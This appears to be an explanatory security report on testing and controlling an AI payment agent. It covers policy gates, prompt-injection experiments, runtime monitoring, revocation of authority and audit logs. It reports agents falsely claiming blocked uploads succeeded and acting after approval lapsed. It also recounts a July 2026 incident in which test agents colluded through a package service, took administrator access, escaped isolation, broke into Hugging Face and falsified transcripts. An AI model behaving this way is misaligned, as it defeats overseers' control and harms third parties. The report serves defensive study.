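### Running the agent with the gate on and off

Scripted calls don't show what the agent does after a refusal. To see that, the company has to run the agent on the same tasks with and without the gate. It needs both runs because a gate can also cause harm. In Ray's paired runs, a few attacks succeeded only with the gate on.

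In a case study of combined defences, Singh and Srinivasa ran a coding agent on small software tasks, some with instructions planted in the files. Their two main experiments had 110 and 300 runs, with each task run twice under each of five arrangements. Every run had its own secret marker and its own local servers to receive uploads. The researchers recorded harm if the marker reached a server, the agent contacted a server it had no permission to use, or a protected file changed. They checked the servers' records and the files themselves rather than the defences' logs.

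| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that did harm, no defences | 7 of 14 | 12 of 36 |
| Attacks that did harm, strict isolation | 0 of 14 | 0 of 36 |
| Harmless runs completed, no defences | 8 of 8 | 24 of 24 |
| Harmless runs completed, strict isolation | 6 of 8 | 12 of 24 |

The zeros are weaker evidence than they look. Half of the first set of attacks did no harm even without defences, so isolation had nothing to prevent in those runs. The 14 runs also came from only seven scenarios, each run twice, so they weren't 14 independent trials.

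The loss of permitted work depends heavily on the choice of tasks. In the second experiment, isolation stopped all 12 harmless runs that needed the network and none of the 12 that didn't. With a different mix of tasks, it could have stopped almost none of the harmless runs or almost all of them. The bookkeeping agent needs a connection for nearly all of its work, so the company would have to test the connections it plans to allow.

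Completion counts can also hide differences between defences. In a smaller study by the same researchers, the agent completed 2 of 6 harmless runs under every defence by the strictest scoring, but one defence had blocked two requests and another had blocked ten. The agent's own account is also unreliable. In a further test, a check blocked four uploads, and the agent reported that each had succeeded. The company should count a payment or an email as complete only if the payment system or mail server has a record of it.

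*NOMOS* shows why a low violation rate must be interpreted with the same care. On airline tasks, the gate cut violations from 66.3% of the agent's changes to 2.6%, but the agent also made only a third as many changes. Because a gate that blocked everything would have no violations, *NOMOS* also reports the share of runs in which the agent finished the task without breaking a rule. The gate raised this share from 32.4% to 47.6%.

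On retail tasks, the overall success rate was 52.4% without the gate and 50.2% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The rate of success without a rule violation rose from 41.0% to 47.8% with the gate, because 52 of the 239 successful runs without it had broken a rule. Most of that gain disappears if one customer confirmation may cover several changes, and the policy isn't entirely clear on whether it may.

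The same paper's banking tests are closer to the invoice case. Attackers reached their goal in 46.5% of 288 runs without the gate, and never with it. The agent did attempt the attacker's payment or password change in 122 of the gated runs, but the gate refused every attempt. In 8 runs, however, the agent responded to the planted instruction by paying someone already in the account's history, which a company would count as a loss. The policy allowed these payments, and the benchmark didn't count them as successes for the attacker.

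### Checking the scores

The program that scores a test can also be wrong. *NOMOS* used a language model to recheck 160 changes that its checker had scored. The model gave a usable answer for 159 of them and disagreed with the checker on 77. *NOMOS* compared these disagreements with the recorded facts and found that the model was wrong in 30 cases and the checker had missed a violation in three. Another 43 came from different readings of the policy, and one remained unresolved.

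The three misses revealed two parts of the policy that the checker didn't cover properly. After the researchers added rules for those parts, the measured violation rate on retail tasks with the gate rose from 3.3% to 6.9%, even though the gate had not changed.

Benchmarks can also overcount successful attacks. In one set of runs, the scoring recorded 11 successful attacks because it counted the calls that the agent attempted. The gate had refused all of those calls, and the attacker gained nothing.

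### What an honest test report contains

Ray proposes a minimum standard for reporting tests of a gate. The report should name the rule language and the outside facts that the gate relies on, such as the supplier file and the clock. It should give the rates of misses and false blocks at the setting the company will use, because an overall accuracy score doesn't show the balance between them. It should disclose whether the agent can see refusals and, if it can, include paired runs. For any statistical guarantee, the report should describe the examples behind it and the attacks it takes into account.

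Ray's results show why a report should include upper limits as well as measured rates. One judge missed 13.8% of violations in his tests, which is within the target of at most 20%. But the upper limit on the miss rate was 26.4%, so he doesn't treat the target as met.

Test reports need to include runs that produced no valid result. Singh and Srinivasa got no valid result from 12 of 80 runs in one experiment because a judge model failed. With one combination of defences, no harm occurred in the 9 valid attack runs, but 12 had been planned. If the three missing runs had all done harm, the result would have been harm in 3 of 12 runs.

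A report on the company's payment gateway might look like this, with invented figures.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| What the company tested | Rule set 14, with the hashes of the gateway and harness |
| Trusted facts | Supplier file, bank's payment record, company clock |
| Proved | No supplier's daily total exceeds €10,000, if the supplier file lists all of its accounts |
| Permitted payments replayed | 300 drawn at random from the last quarter; 2 false blocks; true rate below about 2.1% at 95% confidence |
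| Planted violations | 60 of 12 kinds; none took effect; no miss rate claimed |
| Deliberate mistakes in the rules | 25 introduced; tests noticed 23; two new tests added |
| Paired runs of the agent | 100 invoices planned; 97 with valid results; 91 completed without the gate and 89 with it |
| Rules that never refused anything | One: the ban on paying suppliers under investigation |
| Not tested | Failure of the bank's connection during a payment |

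The entry on the proof includes its assumption, because an account missing from the supplier file would let the supplier exceed the cap even if the proof is correct. The report goes out of date when the rules, the gateway or the tools' arguments change, and the company then has to repeat the tests that depend on whatever changed.

### A control that never blocks anything

The ban in the table may have refused nothing because the agent never tried to pay a supplier under investigation. The rule might also be unable to match any payment, or the payments might be bypassing it. The log looks the same in all three cases.

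*NOMOS* contains an example of a rule that couldn't match. Its compiler wrote rules that prohibited sending things to unknown recipients. These rules checked an argument called `recipient`, but some of the tools they guarded had no argument with that name. One email tool called it `recipients`. Because the rules were prohibitions, the gate let a call through when it found no value to check. In tests on workplace messaging, all 15 successful attacks went through a rule with this fault. A precondition that allowed messages only to known recipients would have blocked the call when the value was missing.

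Comparing the argument names was enough to find the fault, and after the repair none of the attacks succeeded. But the share of harmless tasks that the agent completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%, because many of them also involved people, channels or links that the user hadn't named. The figure was higher before the repair partly because the rule had no effect then.

A report should give the number of relevant calls that reached each control and the number it refused. The airline's confirmation rule guards several tools, including one for sending certificates that the agent never called in a successful recorded run. *NOMOS* lists the rule as unobserved for that tool instead of counting it as a pass. For the invoice agent, the company can create a fictitious supplier, mark it as under investigation, and have a script request a small payment to it every week through the live gateway. If the gateway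 logs a refusal and the payment system has no draft, the rule works and the agent has probably not tried to break it. If a draft appears, the clerk can delete it before any money moves, and the company has to assume that the rule wasn't protecting it in earlier weeks either.

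## Detecting violations, revoking access and containing damage

If the weekly test payment to the fictitious supplier goes through, the company has to find out what else got past the rule, stop the agent and recover what it can. It should plan this before admitting the agent, because an agent can send many emails while people decide whom to call.

### Checking behaviour every second

Behavioural attestation checks a running agent at short intervals and reports whether it has stayed within its limits, whereas a gate checks an action before it takes effect. AEGIS, which Li and colleagues at Texas Tech University published in November 2026, does behavioural attestation for agents on supercomputing clusters. It enforces the signed profiles described earlier, which limit an agent in five areas, from data access to running time.

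A probe in each machine's kernel records when an agent opens, reads or writes a file, uses the network or starts a program. Every second, a collector on the machine signs this evidence and sends it to a central verifier, which compares it with the agent's profile. The verifier also compares agents with each other. If one agent writes a file and another reads it shortly afterwards, the verifier can raise an alert about a hidden channel, even if each agent's behaviour looks normal on its own.

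The response depends on how serious the violation is.

| Violation | Response |
|---|---|
| Minor | Limit the agent's processor time and memory |
| Moderate | Remove its access to shared files |
| Severe | Suspend it |
| Critical | Terminate it and revoke its credentials |

Li and colleagues staged four kinds of attack: instructions planted in shared files, instructions left in temporary storage by another user's job, a compromised tool, and several agents working together to smuggle data out. AEGIS detected all four in each of three trials, with a median delay of about half a second. In a separate comparison on scripted versions of the attacks, AEGIS again detected all four. Inspecting network traffic, auditing file access and strict sandboxing each detected two, and analysing each agent separately detected none.

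The AEGIS test used only four scripted attacks, all chosen by the people who built the detector. Switching off any one of four specialised checks made AEGIS miss exactly one attack. One of those checks looks for known injection phrases and is off by default, so the default settings would have caught three of the four attacks. The test of normal work covered 42 actions in six workflows and produced no false alarms. As with the 42 replayed payments, that result would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 6.9% if the actions were independent. The rate could be higher still, because actions within one workflow are not independent.

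AEGIS also detects a violation only after the first forbidden step. By then, the attacks had typically sent out between 50 and 519 bytes. Even 50 bytes is enough to hold an international bank account number, which has at most 34 characters.

### Delay against cost

The delay was half a second because the researchers started each attack halfway through a one-second interval. If the interval is *T* and a violation is equally likely at any moment, the verifier receives the evidence after *T*/2 on average and after almost *T* in the worst case. Li and colleagues measured how the delay and the overhead change with the interval.

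| Interval | Median delay | Verifier's processor use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 0.05 seconds | 0.439% |
| 1 second | 0.5 seconds | 0.039% |
| 10 seconds | 5 seconds | 0.0039% |

Halving the delay roughly doubles the verifier's work. The kernel probe also adds overhead, and caused a 28% slowdown in a program that only read files. In controlled tests of mixed work at one-second intervals, the total overhead was 1.1% with 10 agents and 4.0% with 500.

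The company has only one agent, so it could use any of these intervals, but none is short enough to protect a payment, because the money may leave before the next report. Li and colleagues accept that some resources may need a check before each action. The company should keep its gates for payments and emails, and use attestation for activity the gates can't detect, such as an unexpected program starting in the agent's virtual machine.

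### Choosing a response

If every alert shut the agent down, false alarms would often stop the company's payments. Tallam lists six responses between allowing an action and denying it: pausing, asking a person, narrowing the agent's permissions, modifying the action, deferring it until some condition holds, and rolling it back. Limiting processor time, the mildest response in AEGIS, would do little here because a fraudulent payment takes hardly any computing, but narrowing the agent's permissions would help more.

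| Signal | Automatic response | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Three refused emails in a row | Hold all the agent's outgoing mail | A clerk |
| An unexpected program in the virtual machine | Suspend the machine | Security staff |
| A draft payment to the fictitious supplier that the test script didn't request | Withdraw all access and hold every unpaid draft | Head of accounts, with security staff |

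These responses are all easy to reverse, so the company can automate them without trusting the detector completely.

Suspending a virtual machine also preserves its memory for investigators. The company normally deletes the machine after each invoice, which would destroy that evidence, so any alert should cancel the deletion. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that modify themselves, likewise recommends isolating suspect data and recording where it came from before deleting it.

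### What keeps running after access ends

If the head of accounts withdraws the agent's access at 10:00 and the harness reports that the agent has stopped, the report is only weak evidence that it has. Khan tested six agent frameworks, and in every one an action could take effect after the program that cancelled the run had been notified of the cancellation. In the five Python frameworks, this happened when a tool was running in a separate thread, which the cancellation didn't reach.

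*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case in which the controller receives confirmation of a cancellation, revokes the agent's token and detects that its process has exited. However, a queue on another machine had already accepted a message from the agent, so a worker there can still carry out the request. The invoice agent might leave the following behind:

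| What remains at 10:00 | What ends it | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| The ability to get new tokens | The token service refuses requests | The agent keeps working |
| Tokens it already holds | The gateway and mail server refuse them once they learn of the withdrawal | They expire by 10:15 |
| A helper agent's ten-minute token | The gateway checks every grant in the chain | It expires by 10:10 |
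| Programs in the virtual machine | The company suspends the machine | They keep running |
| Emails scheduled for later | The mail server checks access again before sending | They go out |
| Drafts waiting for a clerk | The gateway refuses to release them | A clerk may release them |
| Payments already sent to the bank | The bank cancels them, if it still can | The money moves |

How quickly a token stops working depends on its design. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) points out that if the receiver can validate a token without contacting anyone, revoking it is extremely hard. One remedy is to make tokens expire quickly, such as after five minutes. Another is to check each token with a central service, but this takes longer as the chain of delegations grows and stops all work when the service is down. The company could accept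 these drawbacks for payments and emails, and rely on expiry for lookups. Expiry limits the damage only if a helper's token can't outlast the one it came from.

Revoking an agent's tokens leaves its account in place. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that an identity may keep its registration and trusted connections after its session is revoked. If the company ends the contract, it should delete the agent from the registry and every access list.

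Shutting down an agent can trigger another program to act. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a program that begins a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from an agent. The bookkeeping firm might run a backup agent that takes over when the main one goes silent. The company would have to disable the backup first, or the backup would resume the same work minutes later.

Shared helpers cause the opposite problem. Suppose a translation agent works for both the accounts and purchasing departments. If the company shuts it down along with the invoice agent, purchasing loses a service it was entitled to. If the company leaves it alone, it may finish a job that the invoice agent gave it. *VERA* (2026) addresses how to revoke a single delegation when an agent has several. Zhu and Wang record the smallest sets of grants that would each be enough to authorise the helper. If 𝒮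 is the collection of these sets and the company withdraws grant *a*, the sets that still count are

{*S* ∈ 𝒮 : *a* ∉ *S*}

If accounts' grant is revoked, the translator may continue under purchasing's grant, provided either grant is sufficient alone. The system must then explicitly move any continuing work to purchasing's grant, so that the translator doesn't go on using authority from accounts. If the translator needs both grants, it has no remaining authority and must stop.

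Zhu and Wang number each version of a grant so that systems can block actions that arrive after the grant is withdrawn or the task is cancelled. Once the controller withdraws a version, nobody can issue new permissions under it, and every system that can produce an effect must refuse requests that depend on it. In their small scripted tests, a late action got through when the controller only cancelled the task, and also when it withdrew the grant without installing these refusals. The systems rejected the action when the controller both withdrew the grant and installed the refusals.

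The controller can then conclude that nothing can still act under the old grant, that something can, or that the evidence is insufficient. If the bank doesn't reply to the company's query about a queued payment, the evidence is insufficient. If the controller treated the silence as success, a network fault could make an unfinished shutdown look complete.

### Checking authority when a payment commits

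A payment commits at the last moment the payment system can still withhold it. Suppose the gateway checks the clerk's approval at 10:00:00, the clerk withdraws it a second later, and the payment commits at 10:00:02. The check was correct when the gateway made it, but the payment was no longer approved when it committed. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* identifies "checked once, trusted forever" as a recurring cause of security flaws in coding agents.

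*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 security advisories for three agent products. In 12, the approval never covered what the agent did, for example because the user saw a command without its hidden arguments. In the other five, the approval remained valid after something it depended on had changed, such as the contents of an approved script.

Before allowing a payment, the gateway has to find a single approval that matches the current invoice and hasn't been withdrawn. Checking only that the invoice is unchanged isn't enough, because a clerk can withdraw an approval without changing the invoice. Checking the two conditions separately can also fail. Suppose the clerk approves an invoice for €4,300, the supplier replaces it with one for €4,900, and the clerk approves the new version but then withdraws that approval. The first approval hasn't been withdrawn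 and the second matches the current invoice, so both checks pass even though nobody currently approves paying €4,900.

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents notice when they lose authority. Five models worked on tasks whose instructions allowed a change only while the approval and the facts behind it still held. During each run, either the approval or the facts changed. The table shows how many runs ended with an unauthorised change when nothing outside the agent stopped it.

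| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Tool for checking status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some requests. Notice that an approval had lapsed helped every model, so the company should notify the agent when this happens, although the notice can arrive too late. Giving agents a way to check whether an approval was still valid helped much less because most models seldom used it.

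The reliable solution is for the payment system to check the approval and record the payment in one indivisible step. If the approvals are in another system, that system can issue a reservation for one exact payment, which the payment system uses up as it records the payment. The reservation should expire within seconds, because it stands in for the approval until then. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, this arrangement caught withdrawals that a separate recheck had missed, and checking usually took less than a millisecond.

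The check should cover only facts that affect the decision. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) note in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* that a harmless update can change a record's version number just as a serious one does. The payment should still go through if a clerk corrects a typing error in a note on the invoice, but not if the clerk changes the amount.

### What the company can undo

Zhou and Zhang explain that what revocation can prevent depends on how far an operation has progressed. A draft is easy to delete, but nobody can take back an email that a supplier has read. The company may be able to cancel a payment before the bank processes it, but once the money has arrived, the company depends on the supplier or the bank to return it.

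Sometimes nobody knows how far an operation got. If the connection to the bank fails during a payment of €4,300, the money may or may not have moved. Withdrawing the agent's access prevents another attempt but doesn't show whether the first one went through. Until the bank confirms what happened, the gateway should count the €4,300 towards the supplier's daily total.

A retry could pay the supplier twice. Banks and other services can prevent this if each attempt carries the same identifier. But an agent may respond to a failure with a new plan, such as splitting the payment into €2,000 and €2,300, and these would look like two new requests. The company's own software should therefore derive the identifier from the invoice, and refuse any further payment on that invoice while the first is unresolved.

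Restoring the agent requires finding everything the incident may have changed. The list in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* includes memory, summaries, saved plans, permissions and shared files. If a planted instruction made the agent save false bank details in its notes, the agent would still have them after a restart. The company's virtual machine is deleted after each invoice, but the bookkeeping firm may keep notes on its own servers, where the company can't inspect them. The company should have the firm clear those notes, then repeat the admission tests with the invoice that caused the incident.

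Few published descriptions of agent systems clearly explain how to recover from damage. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) reviewed 63 public documents and found recovery or rollback clearly described in two and partly described in 38. The systems may have better procedures than their documents describe, but a company choosing a supplier would have to ask the supplier to find out.

### Keeping a trustworthy log

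Investigators need a record that nobody has altered. AEGIS links its log entries in a hash chain. If *r*ᵢ is the new entry and *h*ᵢ₋₁ the hash stored with the previous one, the log stores

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ)

where *H* is the hash function. If someone edits an old entry, its hash no longer matches and neither does any later one. An intruder who controls the whole log could recompute every hash, so the company should regularly copy the latest one to a system that the intruder can't reach.

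A hash chain can't correct a log entry that was false when it was written. The payment gateway, the mail server and the bank should therefore write the important entries, and the company should treat the harness's transcript as the agent's own report of what it did. Each entry should include the proposed action, the verdict, the version of the grant and the outcome, so that investigators can list every payment made under a grant that later proved faulty.

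### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents were working on a benchmark that measures how well models can exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, each run had its own isolated environment. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal package service that had it. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

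The agents were also supposed to be isolated from each other. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them communicated through the package service, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. Two of the investigators were from the evaluation organisation METR and the third was from Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed the records largely with AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable.

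OpenAI had several chances to intervene before the break-in.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to the benchmark, but on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator access, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
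| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| 8 July | Agents regained internet access through a different flaw |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI started a new investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in and told Hugging Face |

On 5 July, OpenAI preserved the service's storage and closed the flaw it had found, but the leaders of the response didn't realise how significant the agents' messages were. The tests restarted two days later with agents that had the same aims. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked it, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected. According to OpenAI's first public statement, Hugging Face had already stopped the activity on its systems and begun containing the damage when the two security teams made contact.

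Stopping all the activity took longer than finding its cause. On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and blocked the benchmark from running. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work using the family of models mainly responsible, but on 29 July they found another version still in use. Revoking credentials had also not been enough, because on 19 July agents using a different model had found key material left behind by earlier agents, which let them create new administrator credentials. After an incident like this, a company has to replace the keys that sign credentials as well as the credentials.

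The incident also shows why an agent's transcript is weak evidence. The agents wrongly believed that a grader would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them. Wijk and colleagues found falsification in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, all of it small in scale.

Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has restricted network access, moved high-risk work into virtual machines and added separate layers of network control. It also now requires monitoring of the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Such monitors existed before the incident but didn't run on these tests. OpenAI believes its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably optimistic,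 because OpenAI improved the monitoring after learning what the agents had done.

Staff who receive one of the most serious alerts must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The run on 27 June continued because nobody saw a need to stop it, but under the new rule, doubt would have been enough reason to pause it. Thirty minutes is still a long time for agents this fast. More than 50 agents joined the message board used in the attack and sent over a thousand messages within a few hours of the first one. OpenAI is working towards shutting down severe cases automatically.
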